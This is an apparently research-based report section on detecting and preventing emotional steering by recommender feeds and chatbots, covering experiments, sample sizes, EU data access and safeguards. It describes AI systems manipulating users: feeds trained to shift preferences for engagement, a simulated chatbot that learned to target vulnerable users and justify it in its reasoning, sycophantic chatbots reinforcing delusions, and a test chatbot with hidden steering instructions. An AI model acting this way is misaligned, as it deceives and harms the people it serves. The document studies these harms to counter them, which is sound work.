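The observational study *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan et al., 2025) matched Reddit users who took up companion chatbots with similar users who didn't, and compared how each group's posts changed over time. Companion users expressed more emotion and grief and wrote more about other people, but they also wrote more about loneliness. Matching can account only for differences that show up in the data, so it could miss a divorce that someone never mentioned on Reddit but that led them both to take up a chatbot and to write more about loneliness.

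Loneliness and chatbot use may well increase each other. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Dong and colleagues' meta-analysis of 21 papers found positive associations in both directions. Kirk and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. People with poorer social health found the chatbot less engaging than others did, but ended the month wanting more AI companionship. If that pattern is typical, the people with the fewest alternatives may keep using a chatbot they don't especially enjoy.

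These findings also bear on policies aimed at time spent with these systems, such as the break reminders discussed later in this report. Heavy use may be a useful warning sign even if it doesn't cause the problem, but in that case shortening conversations wouldn't by itself give isolated people more social support.

### Whether the bond is attachment or addiction

A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* examined 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. According to *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026), the review concluded that people can form personally meaningful connections, but that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The reviewers instead describe a wide spectrum of involvement.

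Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers use these words. In psychology, attachment usually means a bond in which someone seeks another's comfort when distressed, feels safer because of them and suffers when separated. Kirk and colleagues measured sadness at the end of a conversation, which covers only part of this. They call it a sign of attachment, but people can also be sad when a television series ends. A diagnosis of addiction normally requires loss of control and harm to someone's work, health or relationships, not just frequent use.

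Existing questionnaires often blur these differences. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found that many were adapted from scales for social media or smartphone addiction, and that some may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence. For example, a programmer who can't finish a day's work without an AI assistant and a widower who can't sleep without saying goodnight to one might both agree that they would struggle without it. Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, notes that many studies use the language of addiction, although addiction to social chatbots is not an official diagnosis.

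Shen (2026) takes the possibility of addiction more seriously. Shen accepts the critics' point that there is too little evidence of people suffering bad consequences or becoming unable to function, but warns that real problems could go undiagnosed if researchers are too cautious about the label. Both concerns seem reasonable, and a better questionnaire alone won't resolve them. Researchers would need to follow heavy users long enough to see whether they lose sleep, jobs or friends, and whether those who want to stop can.

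The participants in the delusion study clearly suffered serious harm, however their bond with a chatbot is classified. Some were deluded for weeks, with serious damage to their relationships and careers. Judging by their logs, withdrawal from people and the chatbot's constant agreement may also reinforce each other, because someone who sees fewer friends has fewer chances to hear that an idea is mistaken, and the chatbot is unlikely to say so.

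## How steering can be detected

Moore and colleagues had every message in their participants' chat logs but still couldn't tell whether the chatbots caused the delusions. Anyone looking for covert emotional steering in a company's records faces the same problem, because a system that responds to a person's mood can leave the same log as one that causes it.

Suppose a viewer was tense on 12 of the last 30 evenings, and the feed was full of alarming clips on those same evenings. The viewer may have come home tense from work and the feed responded to the way they scrolled, or they may have come home calm and the clips made them tense. Either way, the log contains alarming clips, long pauses and a late night. The order of events doesn't show which caused the other, because a system that predicts well can change the content before the mood affects anything the viewer types or taps.

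To tell whether work or the feed caused the tension, researchers need to know what would have happened under another policy. If the app showed random clips for the next 30 evenings and work was the cause, the viewer should still be tense on about 12 of them. If the feed was the cause, the number should fall. One person's month proves little because work might also have become easier. Researchers therefore randomly assign many people to each policy and compare the groups. If they can't run an experiment, they can simulate the other policy on a model of the user.

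An investigator has to test both whether the system responds to a user's mood and whether its content changes that mood. Most methods test only one of these.

### Choosing the comparison

The result depends on which alternative policy researchers choose. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest comparing a feed with random recommendations, as an approximation to having no recommender at all. They call the change in a person's preferences under random recommendations the "natural" shift. In simplified form, they measure a feed's distance from it as:

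D = sum over chosen items of (value to the user now − value to the user after a natural shift)

Suppose a viewer chooses ten clips about break-ins. After a month on the feed, the viewer values each clip at 0.9, but after a month of random clips they would have valued each at 0.3. D is then 10 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 6. If they would also have valued each clip at 0.9 after the random clips, D is zero and the feed has only matched their taste.

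A high score is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove harm, since someone who discovers birdwatching through a feed could also score 6. According to the paper, its method will flag some harmless policies. A random feed isn't neutral, because it might bore or upset people.

Carroll and colleagues also show how to estimate these shifts before releasing a new policy. They train a neural network on logs of what users were offered and chose, to infer users' preferences and predict their next choice. They then give the network the new policy's recommendations, add its predicted choice to the user's history, and repeat. In a simulation, this worked almost as well as knowing the true rules by which preferences changed. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 35% worse on their measure than one trained for immediate engagement.

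That test included no real users, and the network modelled preferences, not mood. A model like this can replace a new experiment only if it has logs from past policies that varied enough, ideally at random. If an app has only ever shown alarming clips to tense people, its logs don't show how calm people react to them.

### Experiments on real users

The most direct test uses a *holdout group*, a random set of users whom a company keeps on an older or simpler feed while everyone else gets the new one. Because the assignment is random, a difference in mood larger than chance would produce must come from the feed. Companies routinely run similar comparisons, such as Kuaishou's revenue test of its generated advertisements. A company could measure mood in such a comparison by asking a sample of each group a single question about it.

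A holdout measures the effect of a whole policy but doesn't identify which part of the policy matters. It can also underestimate the effect, because people in the holdout group still follow accounts that the algorithm recommended earlier and see posts from friends who have the new feed. The main obstacle for outsiders is getting permission. Carroll and colleagues pointed out in their 2023 paper on manipulation that companies rarely let researchers monitor deployed systems, because the findings could damage the companies' reputations.

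A browser extension lets outsiders run a randomised experiment without the platform's help. Piccardi's team used one to show that moving hostile posts up or down changed people's anger, and Stray's team ran a six-month experiment, published in 2026. These experiments test whether content in real feeds changes mood. But an extension doesn't reveal why the platform chose a post, so it can't show whether the platform sends hostile posts to people who are already angry. Browser extensions also can't change what people see in phone apps, where they do much of their scrolling.

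### Test accounts and donated records

Automated test accounts can show whether a system responds to signs of mood. A researcher might create 200 pairs of new accounts that behave identically, except that one account in each pair lingers on alarming clips. If those accounts consistently receive more alarming clips than their partners over the next hour, the feed is responding to the lingering. De Freitas and colleagues used a similar approach to audit how companion chatbot apps reply to goodbyes.

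A test account has no mood, so it can't show how the content affects people. It also lacks the years of history that a platform has on a real user, and the platform may recognise it as automated. Using test accounts and a browser extension on the same platform would give much stronger evidence than either alone, because together they would show both how the system responds and how that affects people.

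In data donation, users download their own records and give them to researchers. This is one of the few ways to see what a company's system showed or said to a particular person in private, and Moore and colleagues' 2026 study of delusions depended on it. *The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2026) lists donations among the available sources for studying TikTok, along with the platform's documentation and research interface.

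Donated records, like other logs, don't show whether the system responded to a user's mood or caused it. They become more useful if donors also rate their mood several times a day, and if the platform happens to change its feed for some donors before others. Donors may also differ from other users. Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, who study access to platform data, recommend using donations mainly alongside other sources, for instance to check platform-supplied data. If a donor's records contain clips that are missing from the platform's dataset, the dataset is incomplete.

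### Benchmarks and simulated users

A benchmark scores many chatbots' replies to the same set of prompts. DarkBench is a benchmark for *dark patterns*, a term from interface design for tricks that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. It tests for behaviours including sycophancy and favouring particular brands. The test is easy to repeat whenever a company updates its model.

But in DarkBench another language model judges the replies, so the scores don't show whether people notice the tactics. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) raised this objection and showed 34 people pairs of replies in 11 scenarios, one with a dark pattern and one without. Participants readily spotted things like false claims of authority, commercial motives and intrusive questions. They often missed or excused flattery, politeness and long-windedness, especially when they were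 concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement. Some preferred the manipulative reply because it was comforting or convenient.

The study was small and asked people to compare replies side by side, which probably made the tactics easier to notice than in an ordinary chat. It suggests a company can't rely on complaints to find the gentler kinds of steering. A benchmark can catch flattery that users miss, but a high score doesn't show that the flattery changes anyone's mind, since Akbulut and colleagues found that manipulative cues did not consistently predict changes in belief or behaviour.

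Simulated users allow a longer test, in which the system's replies affect what the user does next. Researchers can run the same simulated user through two policies, which is impossible with a person, and can test treatment that would be unethical for real users. *DelusionEval* (2026) used an approach between simulation and testing with real users, giving newer chatbots real conversation histories to continue. Simulations can show what a system will do if people react in a certain way, but not how many people do react that way, because the researchers or a language model decided that in advance.

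### Objectives and internal tests

Before measuring whether a system steers people, an investigator with access to the company's documents can look for reasons why it might. The stated objective is a starting point, but Carroll and colleagues argue that the whole training set-up matters, because a chatbot can also learn manipulation by imitating text that contains it. For a feed, an investigator would want to know how far into the future the system is trained to maximise reward, which signals count towards that reward, and how engineers choose which version to release, since that choice can favour steering even if no version plans ahead.

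Internal test results are even more informative. A company that compared two versions of a feed and recorded complaints, late-night use and answers to wellbeing questions for each may already have evidence of steering that nobody has looked for. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 GPT-4o update shows how much such records can reveal.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that Google had added risks connected with suicide, self-harm and unhealthy relationships with chatbots to its assessment. Auditors sometimes disagree with the companies they audit, as when FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's reasons for not checking every visitor's age. But Scott and Jahangir warn that these documents don't address whether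 companies are keeping users safe, so they can't replace an experiment.

### How many people a test needs

Small effects require very large experiments. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, and want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is real, which they call 80% power. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

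The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The 2 is there because both groups' averages vary by chance. Since the formula divides by d squared, detecting an effect one-tenth as large requires a hundred times as many people.

| True effect (d) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 390 |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 |
| 0.05 | about 6,270 |
| 0.02 | about 39,200 |
| 0.001 | about 15.7 million |

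The largest effect in Facebook's emotional contagion experiment was 0.02 standard deviations. To have a good chance of detecting an effect that small, a university team would need about 78,400 participants, who would cost $784,000 at $10 each. Kuaishou has more than 400 million daily users and could detect the same effect by asking about one in 5,000 of them how they feel. Small effects across a large population can therefore be detected mainly by the platform itself. A study of a few hundred volunteers that finds no effect can't rule them out.

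Researchers need fewer participants if they measure people before the experiment as well as after it. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts the required sample by 64%, from 39,200 to about 14,100 per group. This probably explains how Nyhan and colleagues could detect a change of 0.019 in hostility towards the other party with 23,377 participants, when the simple formula puts the smallest detectable change at about 0.037 for a sample of that size. Adjustment helps less with mood, because mood changes from hour to hour and earlier answers predict later ones less well.

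### Finding harm to a few people

An average can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a feed worsens the mood of 2% of its users by half a standard deviation and leaves everyone else unaffected. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulation learned to target the same share of users. The average effect across all users is only 0.01 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 157,000 people in each group. If researchers could recruit only from the affected 2%, they would need 63 in each group.

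Researchers can't know in advance exactly who those people are, but they can make reasonable guesses. They could over-recruit the heaviest users, people who scroll at three in the morning, or people with a history of gambling or depression, then weight the results to estimate the effect on everyone. They should choose the groups before looking at the data, because anyone who checks 20 groups at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if the feed harms nobody.

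It also helps to count people in severe distress instead of comparing averages. If 1% of users would be in severe distress anyway and the feed raises that to 3%, about 760 people in each group would be enough to detect the change. This can work even if the researchers are wrong about who is vulnerable.

Researchers can also give otherwise identical test accounts different histories, one of which suggests a recent bereavement or a gambling problem, and check whether the system treats them differently. In studies with real people, it would be wrong to expose someone with depression to a feed that researchers suspect is harmful, but researchers can offer a calmer feed to a random half of the vulnerable people who already use the ordinary one and see whether that half improves.

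### Access to platform data in the EU

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a legal right to request data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. For public data, such as politicians' posts, the platforms decide which researchers qualify (Article 40(12)). For non-public data, national regulators called Digital Services Coordinators vet the researchers and request the data on their behalf (Article 40(4)). The research must concern a "systemic risk" to the EU. The European Commission (2025) lists serious harm to mental well-being among these risks, so a study of emotional steering should be eligible.

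Public data are of limited use for detecting steering because they don't show who saw a post or how they reacted. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) also concludes from earlier studies that the data researchers receive differ from what ordinary users can see. Permission to use the data has become easier to get on at least some platforms. According to Klinger and colleagues, TikTok accepted 34% of applications in the second half of 2024 and 76% in the first half of 2025.

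Non-public data could be far more revealing. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, says such data can include personalised recommendation histories and internal documentation. The results of a platform's own randomised tests would be the most useful data to request, because they already include a comparison with another policy, which a log such as a recommendation history lacks.

This route has produced very little so far. National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). According to notes from a September talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (2026), regulators had still not approved any. Vermeulen and Lemoine write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means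 for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using this kind of access to study Google's AI Overviews. But AlgorithmWatch's account describes only a request, so Vermeulen and Lemoine may have mistaken an application for an approval.

In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) explain why their request for TikTok data about paid political content was rejected. They applied on the day the application portal opened in October 2025. The Irish regulator, which decides because TikTok's European base is in Ireland, refused in February 2026, after about 80 working days. The application failed on five of seven criteria, including data security and the reasons for wanting particular data. It also failed to prove that the applicants were qualified researchers, though they worked full-time at universities, because their documents were in the wrong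 language. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and get help from their university's lawyers and security staff.

Other obstacles are harder to fix with better paperwork. Applicants have to describe data they have never seen, and Bruns reports that the catalogues where platforms are supposed to list their data are still superficial. Klinger and colleagues add that researchers need funding before they apply, but funders often want to know first that the data will be available.

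#### Private chatbot conversations

Researchers can't yet use Article 40 to study private conversations with chatbots. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, but its new obligations, including data access, begin only in January 2027. Even then, researchers' right to access public data won't cover private chats.

It is unsettled whether researchers' requests for non-public data could cover ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT's designation rests on its search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, and many conversations never involve a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, which would strengthen the case for access. Snapchat is a less encouraging precedent because its designation covers the social network but not the messaging service. Researchers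 would also have to show that they could protect extremely personal data, and de-identified transcripts may still contain enough detail to reveal who wrote them.

Article 40 does not cover companion apps with fewer than 45 million EU users. To study those apps, and ChatGPT until at least 2027, outside researchers depend on test accounts, chats donated by users, and whatever the companies choose to share.

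## Safeguards in ranking, training and the interface

A company that wants to stop a feed from agitating its users can change what the feed is optimized for, restrict the data it has about them, or limit how long they use it. The company can also help users notice the feed's effect on them and object to it. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards, but seldom on a system that responds to users' moods.

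### Charging a feed for changing its users

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed making a recommender pay for the changes it causes in people. Their method of predicting those changes from logs, and of comparing them with the effects of random recommendations, also works as a training rule. In simplified form, the recommender's reward becomes:

reward = V(now) + a × V(start) + b × V(random)

All three terms measure the value of the items the user chose. V(now) is the items' value to the user as changed by the recommender. V(start) is their value to the person the user was at the beginning, and V(random) is their value to the person the user would have become after random recommendations. The weights a and b were both 1. A clip that appeals only to the changed user scores well on V(now) and badly on the other two, which reduces the benefit of changing people.

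The test used simulated users, because nobody can directly observe a real person's true preferences. These users drifted towards tastes they expected the feed to satisfy. Some tastes also made users' choices more predictable, which gave the recommender an incentive to push users towards those tastes.

| Recommender | V(now) | V(start) | V(random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
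| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement by giving people new tastes. Judged by their original preferences, what they ended up watching had a slightly negative value. The penalty raised the sum of the three values from 6.33 to 16.05.

That rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers trained the penalised system to increase the same sum. The loss of engagement is easier to interpret. Carroll and colleagues call it slight, but it was about 30%, and it left the penalised system with less engagement than the short-sighted one. Kuaishou considered a 0.61% rise in watch time worth reporting, so few companies would voluntarily accept a loss of this size.

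The penalty still worked when the team trained the recommender on a user model learned from logs. The sum, calculated from the users' true preferences, was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. A company might therefore be able to train a safer feed without first trying unsafe ones on people, though real people will be much harder to model than the simulated users.

In the two-post feed, calm posts yield 50 minutes over five days. Agitating the user on the first day yields 88 minutes, but the user then starts four days agitated. The difference is 38 minutes, so a penalty of more than 9.5 minutes for each of those four days makes calm posts the better policy.

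### Who chooses the baseline

This penalty attributes every agitated day to the feed. The company could instead penalize only agitated days beyond the number a random feed would cause. Half of a random feed's posts would be alarming, so the user would start about two of the last four days agitated, and the feed could cause that many without penalty. Under a heavy penalty, its best policy is two days of calm posts followed by three of alarming ones, which yields 68 minutes. A penalty of this kind would not restore the calm feed, however large it was.

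Someone therefore has to decide which changes count as normal. Carroll and colleagues would ideally use as a baseline how people's preferences would develop if they could see and process all the available content. In practice, the researchers use random recommendations instead. They also warn against using only a person's original preferences as the baseline, since that would reward a system for keeping people exactly as they are.

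Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a baseline such as random recommendations cannot separate welcome changes in preferences from unwelcome ones. They give the example that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A feed of mushroom recipes that led him to enjoy them would be helpful, yet a penalty based on random recommendations would count the change against the feed.

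A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wishing one didn't enjoy a certain kind of film. Ashton and Franklin expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but probably not their wish to be healthy. People also care how their preferences change. Someone may welcome a change they brought about through their own reading but resent the same change if a company engineered it.

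Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender should ask for consent before showing someone content that would change their preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred. If it has inferred a taste for 1970s musicals from one evening's viewing, the user can say that the evening was an exception. The late-night viewer could similarly tell the app that spending twenty seconds on an item about a contaminated water supply did not show an interest in the subject.

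The proposal comes from a short position paper and hasn't been tested in a trial. To ask before each clip, the system would have to predict how that clip will affect a particular person, and viewers would soon find the questions unbearable. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a system could first change people's meta-preferences and then act with their permission. Asking viewers a general question occasionally seems more practical. An answer such as "I want to be calmer at night" would give the company a standard that it didn't choose for itself.

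### Ranking by what people say they want

Some platforms already ask people about individual posts. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey that appears during some viewing sessions and asks how well a video matches the person's interests. Few people see the survey for any given video, so Meta trained a model to predict the answers and used its predictions as one input to the ranking. Of the videos that Meta's earlier rules identified as matching someone's interests, 48.3% did, compared with 63.2% of those the new model identified.

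In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Engagement also rose by 5.2%, so asking people what they want doesn't have to reduce it. But the survey measures whether a video matched someone's interests, not how it left them feeling. A frightened viewer could truthfully answer that a clip about burglary matched their interests a great deal.

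A survey can even ask directly about the behavior the company wants. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), another team at Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, asked people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". The 63,708 answers, from 18 countries, predicted whether people came back the next day better than likes and other engagement signals, and better than answers about whether a video was worth their time. In a 14-day trial, using predicted answers in the ranking increased both return visits and engagement. The agitated user in the two-post example would probably answer "very likely", so ranking by this question could reward agitation as readily as ranking by watch time does.

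*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms said at least one of their models of survey answers was correlated with long-term retention. Other models were not, and the result depended on how the survey was worded. Meta's later trials provide some public evidence that such surveys can benefit a business, but they don't show that users were calmer or better off.

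The timing of a question may matter as much as its wording. Bakhshi and colleagues showed their question immediately after a video, while the emotional response was fresh. Some platforms instead ask about the last session at the start of the next one. Someone asked at breakfast about last night's session has had time to calm down, so their answer is more likely to match what they would choose on reflection.

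Stated preferences can also favour people's own political side, as they did in the feed that Milli and colleagues built from users' ratings. Users could only rate each tweet yes, indifferent or no, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets less hostile to political opponents, instead of at random, the feed contained much less hostility without showing people more from their own side. This combination seems promising, but the researchers assembled the feed afterwards from about 20 tweets per person, and nobody scrolled through it.

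### Ranking by the character of the posts

A feed can also promote or demote posts for what they contain, regardless of who sees them. In the six-month trial by Stray and colleagues, one system promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, but this didn't significantly reduce hostility between political parties. A version that also demoted insults and moral outrage significantly reduced hostility, by 0.042 standard deviations, and users did not report a significantly worse experience. The two versions didn't differ significantly, so the trial is only weak evidence that demoting those posts helped.

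Adding news from reliable and politically varied sources reduced hostility by about as much (0.044), but people liked their feeds less. Stray and colleagues suggest that the news may have upset people or displaced posts they valued. The effects might be larger if a platform ranked everyone's feed this way, because people who post for attention would have less reason to be outrageous, but no experiment on individual users can test that.

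Piccardi's experiment on X, later published as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), had a clearer effect on emotion. Moving hostile posts down in the feed reduced anger without significantly changing how often people used X (1.49 sessions a day against 1.53 in the control group), so a platform could probably make this change without losing many visits.

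These systems reordered or replaced posts after the platform had picked them for each user, so any tendency to exploit mood in that earlier selection would have remained. They also target political hostility, so they would miss a clip about a break-in that contains no insults and takes no side. A company would need a separate measure of alarm to catch such a clip, and a way to avoid burying real flood warnings.

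### Keeping mood out of the system

A simpler rule would forbid ranking systems from using any estimate of a person's emotions. This would stop an openly emotion-aware feed like the one Jain and colleagues simulated, but do much less about an ordinary feed that responds to mood without labelling it.

In a stricter version, engineers could ask some users how they feel, check whether the feed's numerical profiles of those users predict their answers, and remove whatever information makes the prediction possible. But the numbers that reflect mood also reflect ordinary tastes, so removing this information could make the feed worse at choosing recipes, for example, and the next round of training might restore the information about mood.

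Another approach leaves the information in place but stops the system from being rewarded for changing the user. Ashton and Franklin describe work by Farquhar and colleagues, who trace the causal path from a recommendation through a change in the user to the reward, and prevent the algorithm from using that path to increase its reward. In the two-post example, the feed would get no credit for longer viewing tomorrow that resulted from agitating the user today. It could still agitate people by accident. The method also would not help a viewer who arrives already tense, since showing that person an alarming clip produces a reward immediately.

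### Time limits and tests for reliance

Limiting use can change a system's incentives as well as a person's exposure. Suppose the two-post feed can earn credit for no more than 10 minutes a day. Agitating the user earns 8 minutes on the first day and 10 on each of the other four, a total of 48, while calm posts still earn 50. With a limit of 15 minutes, agitation again earns more, 68 to 50. To remove the incentive to agitate, a limit therefore has to be close to the time a calm user would spend anyway, which differs from person to person.

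A reminder that users can dismiss is much weaker, because the system is still rewarded for every minute they stay. OpenAI added such reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. It is unclear whether shorter sessions would make people less lonely or dependent, because the researchers in OpenAI and MIT's four-week trial did not assign how much each participant used the chatbot. A fixed cut-off could also end a conversation just as someone was describing a crisis.

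Companies can test chatbots for behaviour that encourages reliance. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models, which fills part of the testing gap that had let its April update through. Such a test might simulate a user who says the chatbot is their only friend, and check whether the reply supports the user's other relationships or competes with them. De Freitas and colleagues' audit of goodbyes would also work as a release test, and Flourish's score of zero shows that a companion app can pass it.

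Such tests grade what a chatbot writes, but measuring whether people come to depend on it takes weeks of observing real users. The tests also need to include users who appear vulnerable, because the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulation learned to target only those users. Safeguards during training proved unreliable in that study, which is a reason to protect users during the conversation as well.

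### Labelling manipulation as it happens

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and MIT, tests DISARM, a chat interface that tells people when a chatbot is using manipulative tactics on them. The 488 participants, all in the United States, sought advice from a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The chatbot had hidden instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as taking big financial risks, without revealing that it had an agenda.

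Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a private plan that could name one of 17 tactics, such as flattery or false scarcity, and one of five hidden incentives. To keep the pressure subtle, it used each tactic no more than three times and backed off when the person resisted.

The researchers randomly assigned 238 people to a chatbot with DISARM and 250 to the same chatbot without it. After the third reply, people with DISARM saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. A small tag under each later manipulative reply then showed whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the name of the tactic, how it might be affecting the user and which incentive it served. A summary styled like a nutrition label showed the share of replies that had used a tactic.

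This design came out of interviews with 12 people who tried a prototype. They largely ignored a detailed panel beside the chat but read the tags. One participant had felt pushed without knowing how, and said the tags made the pushing more apparent.

| Measure | Without DISARM | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift towards the chatbot's goal (0–100 scale) | 15.30 | 3.30 |
| Rise in confidence (0–100 scale) | 11.15 | 10.73 |
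| Trust in the chatbot's good intentions (1–7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Rating of the advice as biased (1–7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |

People with DISARM shifted 78% less than people without it (d = 0.50), a large effect for a few labels and one of the best results for any safeguard against steering by chatbots. Some of the shift in both groups may be natural drift, because participants discussed statements they had initially rated low and nobody talked to an honest chatbot for comparison. Such drift wouldn't explain the 12-point difference between the groups, since the researchers assigned people at random.

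#### Where the labels came from

DISARM took the tactic and the incentive from the chatbot's own plan, which an ordinary user or an outside watchdog can't see, so it did not detect manipulation itself. Two researchers also labelled 100 replies from the text alone. Their labels agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and a language model's labels agreed with theirs barely more than chance (0.01 to 0.11).

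A provider could read its own chatbot's plans, but a company that had given its chatbot a secret sales goal would have little reason to disclose it, and a company willing to disclose it could remove the goal instead. If the steering had emerged from training on user ratings, there might be no honest plan to read. Williams and colleagues' harmful chatbot, for example, justified its behaviour in its reasoning, so labels based on that reasoning would have reassured people. An independent company could build an interface like DISARM on top of other companies' chatbots, but it would first need a reliable way to recognise manipulation from the conversation.

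#### What the trial leaves open

Since every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, the trial can't show whether the labels helped people tell good advice from bad or just made them distrust everything. People with DISARM also rated the chatbot as less capable, which is consistent with general distrust. A trial with an honest chatbot and some false alarms would help settle this. Some people may also have moved their ratings less because they didn't want to look fooled.

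The trial tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, so the opening warning might account for most of the effect. The trial also covered only one session, and people tend to stop noticing warnings they see often.

In the DISARM group, only 4.6% of messages challenged the chatbot's intentions and 40.5% showed no resistance, although these figures include messages people sent before the notice appeared. People who resisted less tended to shift more, but they may have been easier to persuade in the first place.

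Participants had to send at least seven messages, so they could not respond by simply leaving. The researchers worry that an interface like theirs could become a "protective honeypot" that makes people feel safe continuing to talk to a manipulative system. They suggest that the interface should also offer a clear way to leave, and that the chatbot should drop its hidden goal when a user objects.

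### When disclosure fails

Telling people about a bias doesn't always protect them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites earlier studies in which people still gave biased advice too much weight after learning of the bias, or recognised manipulation without changing what they did. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure could even make people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted, possibly because refusing it then looks like an accusation. People may feel less of this pressure with software, though many of De Freitas's participants were polite to a chatbot that pestered them.

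Unlike a standard disclosure, DISARM points to a particular phrase and explains how it might influence the reader. A line in the terms of service saying that "responses may reflect commercial interests" gives people nothing to act on when they need it. The DISARM trial doesn't show that such a line would work.

Labels would be most useful for tactics that people miss, but people may also be least willing to see those tactics as manipulation. Of the 34 people in the study by Shi and colleagues, 31 recognised unrequested product recommendations as manipulative, but only 17 recognised excessive flattery and 19 padding that prolonged the conversation. When the chatbot in one scenario congratulated a user for stopping their medication, one participant found this heart-warming and took it for emotional and spiritual support.

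People who said they understood AI well were not consistently better at spotting the patterns. The participants were all under 30 and used chatbots regularly, so the results may not apply to older or less experienced users. A "flattery" label might persuade someone who already felt uneasy, but someone who enjoys the praise may find the label rude.

### Showing people what is in their feed

People can also feel that something is wrong with their feed without knowing what to ask for. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, interviewed 12 daily users of Chinese social media apps, all of whom had found their feeds repetitive. Most just kept scrolling. One had marked posts as "not interested" but still got more posts from the same category.

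Xie and Qi, who work at the social media company Xiaohongshu, built RED-REC, an assistant that starts the conversation itself. After someone scrolls past about 20 posts, a button appears. Tapping it produces a message such as "Your feed is about 75% food and fashion" and a note that the person tends to pause on travel posts. The user can then choose more travel, less food or a surprise, and RED-REC asks at most one follow-up question. It replaces 20–30% of the posts at each refresh, so the feed changes gradually.

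In a laboratory study with 28 people, half used RED-REC and half used a similar chatbot that waited for them to speak first. Everyone also tried an ordinary feed and one with a search bar.

| Interface | Topics explored in 15 minutes | Increase in topic entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feed | 2.8 | 0.12 |
| Feed with search | 4.6 | 0.58 |
| Chatbot that waits | 4.1 | 0.43 |
| RED-REC | 7.4 | 1.24 |

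Only half of the people with the waiting chatbot opened it in the first five minutes, and some of the rest later said they hadn't known what to say. Those with RED-REC felt no less in control than those with the waiting chatbot. This suggests that many people would use feed controls if they saw a plain description of their feed and a few choices, and that a settings page will mostly reach people who already know what is wrong.

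The researchers had deliberately filled the feeds with two or three topics and told participants they could respond if the content felt repetitive, and both choices probably encouraged exploration. The study also doesn't show whether people would keep using the assistant at home. Clicks on the new recommendations still count towards the system's reward, and the AI chooses which options to offer, so the controls could become another way to steer people towards whatever holds their attention.

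A topic mix would also be little help to the late-night viewer, whose alarming clips might cover many subjects. A more useful message would be "About two-thirds of the last hour's clips were alarming. Show fewer?" To show this, the company would only need to classify clips, which is easier than reading the viewer's emotions. The viewer would also learn why the world had started to seem dangerous.

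### Consent to being cheered up

An app could show sad users gentler clips without telling them. The main argument for secrecy is that telling people the app has noticed their sadness might embarrass them or make them dwell on it, and most would presumably agree to feel better if asked. The main argument against it is that people who don't know about the feature can't refuse it, correct it when it misreads them, or notice if the company starts using it to sell things.

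A company that wants to lift people's moods without telling them can't yet point to much lasting benefit that would justify the secrecy. Jain and colleagues tested their emotion-aware feed only on simulated users, Stray and colleagues' rankings left wellbeing unchanged, and the lift in mood from Kirk and colleagues' warmer chatbots shrank over the month.

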